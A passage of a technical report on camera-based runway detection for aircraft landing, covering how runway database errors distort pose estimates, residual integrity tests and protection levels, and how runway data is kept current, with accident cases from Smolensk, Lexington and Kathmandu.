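| Width stored as 30 m | 1,875 m away, 113 m up | 1,870 m away, 109 m up | 1,965 m away, 119 m up |
| Length stored as 2,300 m | 2,000 m away, 121 m up | 1,995 m away, 118 m up | 2,065 m away, 125 m up |
| Network finds the pavement end, 300 m before the stored threshold | 1,700 m away, 121 m up | 1,710 m away, 128 m up | 1,555 m away, 110 m up |
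| Database omits a 1% uphill slope | 2,000 m away, 141 m up | 2,000 m away, 141 m up | 1,585 m away, 94 m up |

A wrong runway width causes a distance error in a full-pose PnP solution even when the stored length is correct. The solver can adjust the aircraft's estimated height and pitch to match the runway's apparent length at almost any distance, so the distance estimate depends mostly on the width. The resulting fit also makes the computed angle to the threshold about 0.1° too shallow. The remaining mismatch between the fitted and detected corners is less than 1 pixel at each corner, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary detection error.

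A wrong length doesn't directly affect the width-only design. It could affect it indirectly if the database supplier calculated the slope by dividing the elevation difference by the wrong length. In a full-pose PnP solution, the 100 m length error changes the distance by only about 5 m and the height by 3 m.

Mistaking the pavement end for the threshold guides the aircraft too low, as in the earlier example of a displaced threshold ("Choosing runway and terrain data"). In the width-only design, the 300 m error does not shrink as the aircraft approaches, so this mistake is more dangerous than a small width error, which leaves the glide angle almost unchanged.

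Ignoring the runway's slope has a similar effect on guidance, but the error grows with distance. The system measures height above the runway's surface as if that surface extended back under the aircraft. With a 1% uphill slope, the extended surface is 20 m lower than the threshold at 2 km and 60 m lower at 6 km. The system overestimates the aircraft's height by those amounts, so following its guidance would put the aircraft too low. A downhill slope would put it too high. Daedalean's system uses the stored slope to correct both altitude and glide angle.

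A full-pose PnP solution can make the same mistake if the database gives all four corners the same elevation. The solver attributes the runway's slope to the aircraft's pitch, so the computed pitch is wrong by 0.57°, but the corners still fit perfectly. Taking the orientation from another sensor prevents the solver from adjusting the pitch to fit the slope. The computed distance is then 415 m too short, but the near corners miss their predicted positions by about 15 pixels each, so the error is much easier to notice.

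However, the supplied orientation has to be accurate. At 2 km, a pitch error of 0.1° would change the computed distance by about 90 m even with a perfect map.

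## Testing whether the detection fits the surveyed runway

PnP returns a pose for almost any four points, including four that no real runway could produce. To judge whether to trust the pose, the software can use it to project the surveyed corners into the image and measure how far they land from the corners the network found. The method for setting the largest acceptable distance comes from satellite navigation.

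### The residual test

A GNSS receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the error in its clock. With five or more, it can check whether all the signals fit one position, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A faulty satellite usually makes the fit worse. The version of RAIM that uses the mismatch left after fitting originated with Parkinson and Axelrad and with Brown, according to *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026). *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), by researchers from Stanford and Airbus, applies the same idea to runway corners, with pixel coordinates in place of satellite signals.

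The test statistic, q, is the smallest value that PnP reaches for its weighted sum of squared mismatches:

q = Σ [ (uₖ − Uₖ)² ÷ σᵤₖ² + (vₖ − Vₖ)² ÷ σᵥₖ² ]

The fitted pose projects surveyed corner k to column Uₖ and row Vₖ, while the network predicts column uₖ and row vₖ, with expected errors σᵤₖ and σᵥₖ.

If the corner errors are independent, normally distributed and as large as the network predicts, q follows a chi-squared distribution. The shape of that distribution depends on the number of spare measurements, or degrees of freedom. With four corners and a full pose there are two, and the probability that q exceeds a limit T when nothing is wrong is

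e^(−T/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, T is 2 × ln(100,000), or about 23.0. Bruvik and colleagues compare the square root of q with the square root of T, about 4.8, which is the same test.

The limit depends on the number of spare measurements. If another sensor supplies the aircraft's orientation, five measurements are spare, and the same false-alarm rate gives a limit of about 30.9. If the network finds only three corners and the software has to compute a full pose, no measurements are spare. The fit is then perfect whatever the network found, so the test accepts every detection.

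A system processing 30 images per second would analyse about 2,600 of them between 6 km and the threshold. At a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 images, about one approach in 40 would include a false alarm if the errors in each image were independent. But errors in successive images are similar, so false alarms would tend to occur in consecutive images and affect fewer approaches. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, spaced measurements from a real approach one second apart to bring the correlation between their errors below a third of its maximum.

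Bruvik and colleagues' version of the test is the better one to implement. The algorithm printed in *Predictive Uncertainty* calculates the chi-squared probability density at q and rejects the detection if the density is high. With two degrees of freedom the density is highest at q = 0, so this rule would reject the best fits and accept the worst. The paper's text describes the correct rule, so this is presumably a misprint. Bruvik and colleagues also divide by the expected errors at the start, whereas the printed algorithm divides at a late step, which is exact only if every corner has the same expected error.

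When the aircraft is lined up with the runway, the two spare measurements test whether the far end has the right width compared with the near end, and whether both ends tilt at the same angle. The eight coordinates describe the width, sideways position, vertical position and tilt of each end of the runway in the image. The solver can match both sideways positions by adjusting the aircraft's sideways position and heading. It can also match both vertical positions by adjusting height and pitch, so the test does not check how high in the image the far end appears. But the solver has only distance to match two widths and only roll to match two tilts, which leaves one measurement of each to check.

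### The 184 m test

The Stanford and Airbus researchers trained their networks on 10,093 images from LARD and validated them on 1,261 others. They describe the split as random, so the same runways could appear in both sets, and they note that the networks still need testing on real images.

Their networks score each cell of a coarse grid for how likely it is to contain a given corner, then average the cells' coordinates, weighted by those scores. This locates the corner more precisely than picking a single cell would. Using this output layer instead of a conventional one reduced the mean error from 1.46 to 0.80 pixels in the smallest of three standard networks, from 2.50 to 0.65 in another, and from 10.59 to 0.50 in the third. The errors are measured on a 224 × 224 crop that the software had often shrunk to that size, so each pixel could cover several pixels of the original image.

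The researchers used the smallest network for the residual test. On ordinary validation images, q closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve. They also tested a common failure, illustrated by an image in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. To reproduce this error across the whole validation set, they kept the network's predictions, moved the surveyed points 184 m further away and recalculated q. The resulting values were clearly separated from the normal ones.

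Because they moved the surveyed points and not the predictions, they also simulated a map error. A database that overstated the runway's length by 184 m would produce the same values of q. The test shows that the map and the detection disagree, but not which is wrong.

The separation may not carry over to other cameras and runways. For the 3,000 m by 50 m example runway seen from 2 km away, with expected errors of 1 pixel, the test can miss a large error in the stored data. If the network finds every corner exactly but the stored far end is 184 m too far away, the far edge's predicted width in the image is wrong by less than 3 pixels. q is then only about 3, well below the limit of 23, so the test would almost never detect the error. However, the solver places the aircraft only about 4 m too close and 3 m too low, and a pitch error of 0.08° accounts for the rest of the mismatch. If the orientation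 is supplied, the solver can't adjust the pitch, and q rises to about 38, above the limit of 30.9 for that case.

### Whether the predicted uncertainties are right

The test divides by the expected errors, so it is reliable only if they are accurate. A network's uncertainty estimates are calibrated if they match how often errors of each size occur. For example, its 90% ranges should contain the true position 90% of the time. A network could achieve this by giving the same very wide range for every image, so researchers also measure sharpness, or how narrow the ranges are.

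*Predictive Uncertainty* reports that its network was slightly overconfident and suggests increasing the predicted standard deviations by about 20%. If errors are 20% larger than predicted, q is 44% larger, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Overstated uncertainties make q too small, so the test misses more faults. The paper is therefore wrong to recommend erring towards overstatement to keep the test sensitive, although overstatement is safer for the pose's error bounds, which become wider.

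Its validation set is also too small to confirm the limit. Even if none of 1,261 images had produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 400. A limit of 23 depends on very rare errors rather than the ordinary ones the calibration curve covers.

The normal distribution is least reliable for rare errors. Valentin and colleagues simulated corner errors with a standard deviation of 1 pixel three-quarters of the time and 3 pixels the rest of the time. Even if the software used a single standard deviation that matched the overall spread of these errors, about 1.7 pixels, the false-alarm rate would be roughly 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the intended rate.

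Valentin and colleagues also compared three ways of converting corner uncertainty into pose uncertainty. The fastest approximates the projection as linear near the best pose and took 0.4 milliseconds. The other two draw hundreds of random samples and took about 50 to 300 milliseconds. All three were well calibrated when corner errors were normally distributed, but the fast method gave poor results with the long-tailed errors, probably because it underestimated the uncertainty. On one real approach, smoothing the fast method's output over time halved the uncertainty in each direction. The smoothed estimates remained calibrated for each direction separately but not for all three jointly.

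Klushyn and colleagues found a similar gap on Airbus's landing images. A normal distribution described the corner errors well, much better than it described the errors in their tests on photographs of people. But the position uncertainties calculated from those corners were less well calibrated. The team attributes this to the straight-line approximation, which is poor at long range, and to treating the camera's properties as exact.

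Conformal prediction uses a separate calibration set of labelled images to find how much margin a prediction needs to be right at a chosen rate, without assuming a normal distribution. Zouzou and colleagues applied it to the boxes that detectors draw around runways. The guarantee holds for new images that resemble the calibration set. The method needs a great deal of data at the error rates that landing requires. A finite margin with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 calibration examples.

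### Protection levels

A detection can pass the residual test and still give a wrong position, so the system also computes a protection level. This is a bound on the position or orientation error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected. The system compares it with the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the operation. If the protection level is larger, the aircraft must not rely on the camera.

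Bruvik and colleagues calculate a separate protection level for each direction of position and each axis of rotation:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The last term covers ordinary errors. σ is the standard deviation of the computed position or angle, and k is the number of standard deviations that gives the required probability.

The other term covers an undetected fault. When one corner is misplaced, the solver shifts the pose to fit part of the error and leaves the rest as residual. The slope g is the largest ratio of pose error to residual across all corners and directions of displacement. λ is the largest residual from a fault, in standard deviations, that the test could miss with more than the permitted probability.

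To calculate λ and k, they assume that each corner is badly wrong in 1 image in 10,000, independently of the others. They allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 that the true error exceeds the bound without warning, and assign half of it to faults. With four corners, a fault occurs in about 4 images in 10,000, so the test may miss no more than 1.25% of them. These assumptions give a λ of about 7 and a k of about 4.6.

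In the example camera's view from 2 km, the most damaging fault is a sideways error in one of the near corners. Suppose the network places a near corner 63 pixels to one side of its true position. The solver accounts for most of this by changing the distance, and each far corner then misses its detected position by only about 5 pixels. The residual is 7 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 4.8, but ordinary errors in the other direction would hide it in about 1 case in 80. For this fault g is about 95 m, and σ for distance is about 15 m, so

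95 × 7 + 15 × 4.6 ≈ 734 m

Bruvik and colleagues found a consistent result in simulation, with a protection level of more than 700 m along the approach at a distance of 2 km. The protection levels for sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 m. The one for height may be the more serious obstacle, because an aircraft on a 3° approach is only about 120 m up at that distance. The protection level was less than 0.5° for pitch, but more than 4° for both roll and heading.

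Supplying the orientation from another sensor reduced the protection levels to less than 140 m along the approach, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m in height. These figures were calculated as if the supplied orientation were exact. One pixel in this camera corresponds to 0.008°, so an orientation error of a few hundredths of a degree would be larger than the corner errors in the simulation. A real system would have to include that uncertainty, which would raise its protection levels.

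Adding keypoints also lowers the protection level. With the camera 1 km from the threshold and 150 m up, the level along the approach fell from more than 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and less than 26 m with 30. Most of the gain comes from the first few additions, because four corners leave little to check against. With many keypoints, the level is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so quadrupling them only halves it. Protection levels are also proportional to the corner errors, so the 20% correction to the predicted uncertainties would raise every level by 20%.

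Each extra keypoint needs a surveyed position. Points calculated from the surveyed runway ends and width can help detect a mistake by the network, but any error in the map will also affect those points.

All these results come from simulation, with normally distributed errors of 1 pixel and no images. The fault rate is an assumption, because nobody has fault records for runway detection networks like those GNSS operators have for satellites. The rate matters because, with four corners and an unknown pose, the method can account for only one bad corner at a time, so the chance of two has to fit within the total permitted risk. If each corner were badly wrong in more than about 1 image in 800, the chance of two independent faults would alone exceed the permitted risk, and the method could not give a protection level.

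In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) check a network's estimate without assuming fault rates. They divide the possible aircraft positions and pitch angles into small regions and calculate in advance which pixels the runway could occupy from each one. The software uses these patterns to remove other objects from the image and identify the region the aircraft is in. If the network's estimate falls outside that region, the software replaces it with the region's centre. The guaranteed bound on the error applies to black-and-white images in which nothing else looks like a runway, and the model includes pitch but not roll or heading. The model also assumes the runway's length and width are known, so a wrong width in the database would invalidate the bound.

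### Corners that go wrong together

The calculations so far treat corner errors as independent, but Valentin and colleagues report that errors at different corners are sometimes correlated in real sensor data. When they simulated errors with a correlation coefficient of 0.7 and left the correlation out of the model, all the estimators underestimated the uncertainty in the pose.

Correlation can also keep the residual test from detecting errors. Suppose the network places all four corners 10 pixels too far to the right. A heading change of 0.08° has the same effect on the image, so the solver returns the wrong heading and q is zero. *Predictive Uncertainty* acknowledges that if all the pixel errors are perfectly correlated, the fit can be perfect and the fault undetectable.

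With the orientation supplied, the same 10-pixel shift gives a q of about 62 at 2 km, twice the limit. But an error of 0.08° in the supplied heading would give the same value even if every corner were in the right place. The software therefore has to allow for heading error when it sets the limit, which makes the test less sensitive to such shifts.

Modelling the correlation between errors recovers some sensitivity. At a correlation of 0.7, the solver absorbs the shared part of the errors, and only 30% of the variance reaches the residual. A test that accounts for this can detect faults a little over half the size of the smallest faults detectable by a test that assumes independence.

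Large mistakes can be correlated too. A network that misidentifies the far end of the runway misplaces two corners at once, as in the 184 m example. If corners failed independently, any two would be wrong together in only about 6 images in 100 million. But if the network misidentifies the far end in 1 image in 10,000, the risk from that failure alone is ten times the total that Bruvik and colleagues allow. Their four-corner protection levels therefore don't cover this failure, which the earlier paper used to demonstrate the test. Covering it would require more keypoints or a supplied orientation.

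### Map errors that leave no residual

An error in the database can move all the corners at once, and then the test fails completely. The proof is short. Let Xₖ be the true position of corner k, and t a trial position for the aircraft. The corner's place in the image depends on the aircraft's orientation and on the difference Xₖ − t. Now suppose the database has shifted every corner by the same vector s, so that it holds Xₖ + s. Seen from the position t + s, the difference is

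(Xₖ + s) − (t + s) = Xₖ − t

The shifted map seen from t + s therefore gives the same pixels as the true map seen from t. Every trial pose for either map has a counterpart for the other with the same mismatch. The smallest mismatch is then the same for both maps, so q does not change, and the computed position moves by s.

This argument holds regardless of the number of keypoints, the size of the network's errors or whether another sensor supplies the orientation. Better detection therefore does not help, and neither do extra keypoints if their stored positions have also moved.

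The shift cancels out in the aircraft's position relative to the stored runway, so camera guidance remains correct. GNSS guidance is wrong because it steers the aircraft's true position towards the stored coordinates. For example, the aircraft might be landing to the north with a database that places the runway 20 m too far east. The camera would still lead it to the real centreline, but GNSS would lead it 20 m to the right, 5 m from the edge of a 50 m wide runway.

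Several mistakes described in earlier sections are shifts of this kind. Leaving out a geoid undulation of −30 m raises every stored corner by 30 m, and the corners still fit. Confusing two parallel runways of the same size and slope also leaves no residual, and the guidance then leads accurately to the wrong runway.

Other map errors can also go undetected. If the software has to find the orientation itself, rotating the whole stored runway has no effect on q, because the solver rotates the aircraft to match. If every stored dimension is 10% too small, the solver makes the distance and height 10% too small, and the fit is again perfect. Supplying the orientation reveals the rotation error but not the scale error.

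The table shows q for several map errors when the aircraft is on the example approach, 2 km from the threshold and 121 m above it. In each case, the network finds every corner exactly, and the expected errors are 1 pixel.

| Map error | Error in full-pose position | q, full pose (limit 23) | q, orientation supplied (limit 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corners 20 m too far east | 20 m too far east | 0 | 0 |
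| Length and width both 10% too small | 200 m too close, 12 m too low | 0 | 0 |
| 1% uphill slope omitted | 20 m too high | 0 | About 1,800 |
| Far end 184 m too far away | 4 m too close, 3 m too low | 3 | 38 |
| One near corner 5 m too close to the centreline | 195 m too close, 16 m too low | 5 | 122 |
| Width stored as 45 m instead of 50 m | 193 m too close, 16 m too low | 11 | 116 |

With only four corners and no supplied orientation, none of the six errors reaches the limit, and some of the hardest to detect are among the most harmful. An accurate orientation source makes four of them detectable.

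Averaging the mismatches over several images can help detect errors that leave a small residual. The network's random errors change from image to image, while a wrong width in the map shifts the corners the same way every time. Averaging over ten roughly independent images would reduce the random part by a factor of about three. A persistent residual doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because the network could also consistently misplace the edges of a particular runway. Averaging can't help with the errors in the first two rows of the table, because they leave no residual.

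Protection levels can include map errors if the designer adds them to the list of possible faults. Magnetic navigation, which finds an aircraft's position by comparing measurements of the Earth's magnetic field with a stored map, is one example to follow. Shankar, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *AMISS* that map faults are hard to handle because the system treats the map as the truth. They assume a 1 in 10,000 probability that any one survey point is wrong, and a separate 1 in 10,000 probability that a whole section of the map is bad. They expect real survey faults to cluster, but their model leaves this out.

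For a runway, the equivalent list would include a wrong width, a wrong length, a wrong slope and a shift of the whole runway. Each of the first three errors moves several corners but has only one unknown, its size, so it is easier to test for than several corners moving independently. The residual may then be enough to bound the error's effect, although the table suggests the bound would be wide with four corners.

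If the whole runway is shifted, the residual is zero however large the shift, so the slope g is infinite, and so is the protection level for latitude and longitude. A fault in an entire satellite constellation is a comparable case in GNSS monitoring, and a receiver can check for it by comparing one constellation with another. Shankar and colleagues suggest a similar check where maps from separate sources overlap. Two runway databases copied from the same official survey would not count as separate sources.

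The designer could instead leave whole-runway shifts out of the calculation and count their probability against the permitted risk. Shankar and colleagues assume a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a bad map. At that rate, the probability of a shift would be ten times the total risk in Bruvik and colleagues' example. Evidence that the runway is in the right place therefore has to come from checks on the data before flight, or from a sensor whose position doesn't depend on the map ("Working out whether the camera, the map or the navigation is wrong").

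## Keeping the data current and finding its errors before flight

If a database shifts every corner of a runway by the same amount, the residual test cannot detect the error, so someone has to find it before takeoff. Errors may enter the data at the survey or at a later handover. A correct value can also become outdated when an airport moves a threshold and the stored map is not updated. Aviation manages outdated values with a shared calendar.

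### How a runway change reaches the aircraft

Planned changes to runways and taxiways take effect worldwide on common dates 28 days apart, a schedule called the AIRAC (Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control) cycle. Under the ICAO rules quoted in the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Postponement of Changes to Aeronautical Information* (2023), a change must reach recipients at least 28 days before it takes effect, and the new information must then stay unchanged for another 28 days unless it is temporary. For major changes, ICAO recommends 56 days' notice.

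Suppliers need most of that time. Jeppesen, a large supplier of charts and navigation data, gives these dates for the cycle that took effect on 4 January 2018.

| Date | Days before effective date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2017 | 56 | States publish major changes |
| 23 November | 42 | States publish ordinary changes |
| 7 December | 28 | Last day for changes to reach recipients |
| 15 December | 20 | Supplier starts extracting navigation data |
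| 18 December | 17 | Supplier starts sending ARINC 424 files to avionics makers |
| 21 December | 14 | Avionics makers start delivering converted databases |
| 4 January 2018 | 0 | Changes take effect |

ICAO gives the same 20-day cut-off in a course on approving navigation procedures, and expects airlines to have the finished database at least a week before the effective date. On the last day of a cycle, an aircraft is therefore using data that States had published nearly seven weeks earlier.

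The process starts much earlier for construction projects. In the United States, the FAA's *Aeronautical Data Team Cut-Off Dates* asks airports to coordinate any change that affects instrument procedures 18 to 24 months before the project ends, and to submit the data six to nine months before publication. Coordinates submitted that early may describe the planned runway, so the airport should survey the finished one and compare the two.

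Jeppesen receives about 47,000 submissions per cycle from 246 providers, in 24 languages and with no standard format (Jeppesen, 2026). The typical problems it lists include late publication, late postponement and publications that never arrive. Staff notice the missing publications from gaps in the numbering.

### Maps and terrain models may be older

The AIRAC schedule sets the dates on which States publish, but it does not require suppliers of AMDBs or terrain models to revise their products every 28 days. Universal Avionics' *Avionics Database Release Schedule* lists databases that the company updates every 28 days, including the navigation database, and others that it updates every 84 days or only as needed.

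Skywise calls its AMDB up to date but states no update interval. The official data and the satellite image for each airport have separate dates. A new edition could still contain a runway outline traced from an image taken before the runway was last rebuilt, so a buyer should ask for the image date at each airport.

Slow updates are reasonable for bare ground, which changes little in a year, but less suitable for cranes and new buildings. ICAO requires the AIRAC schedule for runway data but only recommends it for obstacle data.

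One aircraft can carry databases of very different ages. On 10 April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tu-154 crashed in fog while approaching Smolensk, Russia, killing all 96 people on board. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *Final Report Tu-154M tail number 101, Republic of Poland*, the navigation database was valid until 6 May 2010, but the terrain warning system was using terrain data from September 2002 and airport data from April 2003.

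Updating the airport data would not have helped, because the supplier had never included Smolensk's military airfield. The warning system still had terrain heights, and it gave its first alert 54 seconds before the aircraft hit a tree and lost part of its wing. The expert pilots who assessed the flight for the Committee attributed the accident to the crew descending below the permitted height without seeing the runway.

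The aircraft's manual called for crews to switch off the terrain alerts at an airport that was not in the database, but this crew left them on. Had they followed the manual, they would have lost the warnings of terrain ahead, though not the separate alert for descending too fast. A missing airport also affects a camera-based runway detector, which then has no map prior and no runway dimensions for computing position. The detector should report that it has no map and should not match the detected runway to the nearest airport in its database.

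The same flight also shows how a wrong datum gets past supplier checks. The crew typed in their own waypoints from charts that used SK-42, a Soviet coordinate system, and did not convert them to WGS-84. Near Smolensk, the standard conversion moves a point by more than 100 m, mostly east–west. The runway there also lies nearly east–west, so the mistake would have shifted the waypoints much more along the approach than to the side. An aircraft following them would still have looked well lined up.

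### Changes that only a NOTAM announces

A NOTAM is a notice to pilots of a temporary or urgent change. Under the ICAO rules that the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji quotes, a change lasting less than three months may appear only in NOTAMs. A permanent change made at short notice also starts as a NOTAM, and the State then has up to three months to add it to its AIP. Suppliers can wait for the AIP update before changing the database, so a stored map may be wrong for more than three months even though it has not expired.

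Suppose an airport closes the first 300 m of the example runway for six weeks and paints a temporary threshold beyond the closed part. If the network finds the temporary threshold, the camera guides the aircraft to the usable runway, while GNSS guides it to the stored threshold, among construction vehicles. If the network instead finds the old pavement edge, which is still visible, the camera and GNSS both guide the aircraft to the closed part, and because they agree, only the NOTAM reveals the danger.

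NOTAMs are a poor way to describe changes to an airport. In 2006, the airport in Lexington, Kentucky, was finishing a project to shift its main runway 325 ft (99 m) southwest and rename its taxiways. According to the FAA case study *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, the airport reopened on 20 August after repaving, with a local NOTAM about a closed taxiway. A week later, a regional jet took off from the wrong runway, which was half as long as the main one, and 49 people died.

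The FAA's *Findings* (2022), which reproduces the US accident investigators' conclusions, confirms that the taxiway labels on the crew's chart were wrong and that the local NOTAM was missing from their flight paperwork. But the investigators concluded that the missing NOTAM was not a factor, because the crew did not need it to find the runway. They attributed the accident mainly to the pilots' failure to check which runway they were on.

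The chart still shows how hard it is to keep a map current during construction. An FAA spokeswoman said the agency did not change maps for every project and relied on notices to crews (AviationPros' *Comair Warns Pilots About Ky. Airport*). Jeppesen issued a new chart on 8 September, but it did not match the signs and markings either (FlightGlobal's *Comair advises crews that revised chart of airport where CRJ200 crashed*). The airport had meanwhile delayed building a taxiway to avoid disturbing the crash scene. The FAA then asked airports to send out diagrams of construction work, because NOTAMs contain no maps and "in many cases, the NOTAM system may be inadequate" (AviationPros' *FAA Wants Airports to Do a Better Job of Giving Runway Info*).

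The Lexington accident happened on take-off and involved no camera system, so it is evidence only about maps. But its 99 m shift is a realistic size for a runway change. If a landing system's map had not included the shift, GNSS guidance to runway 22 would have used the old threshold and brought the aircraft in about 5 m too low on a 3° approach.

### The threshold that never moved

Cancelling a planned runway change too late causes the opposite error, because the map then shows a change that was never made. According to ICAO's manual, a NOTAM cancelling the change less than 28 days before its effective date generally leaves too little time to restore the old values in aircraft databases. Charts follow a different schedule, so they may also disagree with the database.

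*Final report on the Investigation of Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines* (Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 2015) describes how this happened at Kathmandu. On 1 January 2015, Nepal announced that the threshold of runway 02 would move 120 m north on 5 February. On 4 February, it postponed the change by NOTAM, but the cut-off had passed, so the navigation databases took effect with the new threshold. Further NOTAMs extended the postponement, and Nepal cancelled the change on 1 April. The charts for the cycle after the accident still showed the new position.

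The new coordinates were also wrong. Nepal had published the existing threshold to a thousandth of a second of arc, but gave the new one only in whole seconds:

- existing threshold: 27° 41′ 02.007″ N, 85° 21′ 12.215″ E
- planned threshold: 27° 41′ 06″ N, 85° 21′ 13″ E

The planned point is about 123 m north and 21.5 m east of the existing one. If the runway's direction is 22° from true north, the distance to the left of the centreline is

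123 × sin 22° − 21.5 × cos 22° ≈ 26 m

which agrees with the Commission's figure. The Commission's findings mention the low resolution, but correct rounding could have moved the point sideways by no more than about 19 m. A point 120 m along the centreline would have a longitude of about 13.9 seconds, so somebody seems to have dropped the decimals. Rounding up to 14 would have put the threshold within about a metre of the centreline.

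On 2 March, a Turkish Airlines crew reported that all their navigation readings were perfect at the minimum height, but that the aircraft was too high and off to the left. The wrong threshold would cause both errors. Two days later, before the airline had acted on the report, another of its aircraft descended into fog with the autopilot on until 14 ft above the ground. Its main wheels touched down 21.6 m and 32.1 m left of the centreline, so the middle of the aircraft was about 27 m left, within a metre of the database error. The runway extends only 23 m to each side of the centreline. The aircraft ended up on the grass, and one person was slightly injured during the evacuation.

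The Commission gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue below the minimum height without seeing the runway, and did not list the coordinates as a contributing factor. A later ICAO presentation, *Lessons Learned Runway Excursion Accident of Turkish Airlines TC-JOC*, does list them. ICAO's list is more convincing on this point because the database determined where the autopilot took the crew, even though they should not have been relying on the autopilot that low.

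A camera would probably not have prevented this landing, since visibility was close to zero. In clear weather, a system that computed position from the detected runway could have led an aircraft to the real centreline, but its map checks might still have missed the error. At 5 km, an offset of 26 m is 38 pixels in the example camera, well within a search window of 200 pixels to each side. If the software built the runway outline from the wrong threshold and the correct far end, it would be rotated by about half a degree. In a full-pose solution, that rotation would appear as an error in the aircraft's estimated heading, which only an accurate heading from another sensor would reveal.

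### Causes of error and their effects

The ground also moves. Australia drifts north-north-east by about 7 cm a year, and its 1994 national datum moves with the continent, while GNSS coordinates do not. By the end of 2026, a runway position in that datum differs from its GNSS position by about 2.3 m, more than twice the official accuracy requirement. At 1 km, the difference is 17 pixels in the example camera. Australia's 2020 datum reduces the difference to about half a metre, so the map's documentation has to state which datum the map uses.

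The table lists the main causes of error. Sizes are from the cases and examples above and from earlier sections.

| Cause | Example size | Effect in a camera system | Most useful check before flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey or rounding mistake at one end | 26 m sideways | Stored runway is turned; looks like a heading error | Is the threshold on the centreline? |
| Wrong horizontal datum | Over 100 m | Whole runway is shifted; no residual | Recent imagery at several nearby airports |
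| Missing geoid undulation | 30 m in height | Whole runway is too high or low; no residual | Does ellipsoid height equal elevation plus undulation? |
| Ground movement | 2.3 m | Small shift of the whole runway; no residual | Datum and reference date |
| Pavement end stored as threshold | 300 m along the runway | Guidance starts from the wrong point | Does the displacement match the distance between the two points? |
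| Runway rebuilt | 99 m along the runway | Camera and GNSS guidance disagree | NOTAMs, and imagery taken after the work |
| Runway renumbered | None | Correct outline, wrong or missing name | Number against current magnetic bearing |
| Airport missing | No data | No map prior and no computed position | Search for the destination and alternates |

Runway renumbering needs its own check because the runway itself doesn't move. Runway numbers are magnetic bearings in tens of degrees, so an airport eventually changes them as the Earth's magnetic field shifts. If a controller clears an aircraft to runway 23 and the database still lists it as 22, the software may find no match or, at an airport with several runways, match the wrong one.

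### How often published positions are wrong

Published measurements of the error rate in official runway coordinates are scarce. Bougacha and colleagues found errors of a few metres, but in an open database. Accident reports describe single failures without counting the correct entries. Shankar and colleagues assume an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for magnetic maps.

Confirming an error rate that low would take a great deal of checking. If an auditor checked one runway at each of the 2,300 airports in Skywise's runway database and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 770, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent checks without an error. Checking all 2,300 airports in each of the year's 13 cycles would give almost that many checks, but they would not be independent, because most entries stay the same from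 one cycle to the next.

Suppliers handle so much data that even a low error rate matters. If one in 10,000 of Jeppesen's submissions contained a mistake, there would be nearly five faulty submissions per cycle. Few of them would concern a runway threshold, but designers have no public figure for the number that would.

### Checks before flight

An airline can run most of the checks on the ground when a new database arrives, and repeat the ones that depend on the day's notices before each flight.

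The first check is to confirm which data the aircraft is carrying. ICAO expects operators to make sure the correct version is on board, to act on errors suppliers report, and to report any they find. A camera system needs this check separately for its runway, terrain and navigation data, and the check must also cover the datum, height reference and image date. But the Kathmandu database would have passed this check, because it was the correct version for the cycle.

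Comparing the new edition with the previous one takes little effort and would have revealed more. Software can list every runway point that has moved by more than a metre or two and prompt the user for the official notice that explains each move. At Kathmandu, it would have listed a threshold that had moved by 125 m. The same program can test whether each threshold lies on the centreline, whether length and displacement agree with the coordinates, and whether a position has lost its decimals.

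These tests have to use the data after the avionics maker has converted it to its own binary format, which Jeppesen (2025) calls packing. Tests run before packing would miss any errors it introduces, so the airline should ask the maker for a readable copy of the final values.

Comparing the data with a second supplier's catches mistakes that only one supplier made, but not errors in the official survey that both copied. The two sources may also share a supplier. Jeppesen (2021) lists flight management, charts, terrain warning and synthetic vision among the uses of its navigation data, so four systems in one cockpit could agree because they all contain the same wrong number. Skywise is a better second source because it uses satellite imagery to locate the points in its runway database. If official thresholds are accurate to 1 m and Skywise's to 5 m, a difference of more than about 5 m (√(1²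 + 5²)) is worth investigating, but Australia's 2.3 m would be too small to notice.

An airline can also compare the map with a satellite image taken after the last construction work. The image's own alignment may be off by several metres, so the comparison can reveal a displaced threshold or a wrong datum but can't confirm an accuracy of 1 m. Checking several airports in one country helps to identify the cause. If all their runways are off by the same distance in the same direction, a wrong datum is a more likely cause than separate survey mistakes.

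NOTAM screening should look for closed or shortened runways, moved thresholds, new runway numbers, and postponed or cancelled changes. Telling the crew about these is not enough. At Kathmandu, the airline told its crew that Nepal had postponed the change, but neither knew that the database still contained it. The software should therefore compare the stored threshold with the position in force under the NOTAM, and switch off the map for that runway if they differ. The screening should also include notices that airports distribute only locally, because Lexington's local notice never reached the flight paperwork.

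Cameras across a fleet can find errors that all these checks miss. On each clear-weather landing, the system can compare the runway position measured by the camera and GNSS with the position on the map. If the error on a single landing has a standard deviation of 10 m and is independent from one landing to the next, the average error over four landings has a standard deviation of 5 m. A map offset of 26 m would then be easy to detect, while an offset of 2.3 m would need about 500 landings to be equally clear.

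A tilted camera mount or a bias in the network would not average out this way. Landings in both directions help identify a mounting error. If the camera points slightly too far to one side, the runway appears too far north when the aircraft lands one way and too far south when it lands the other way, whereas a map error stays on the same side. Using several aircraft helps for the same reason.

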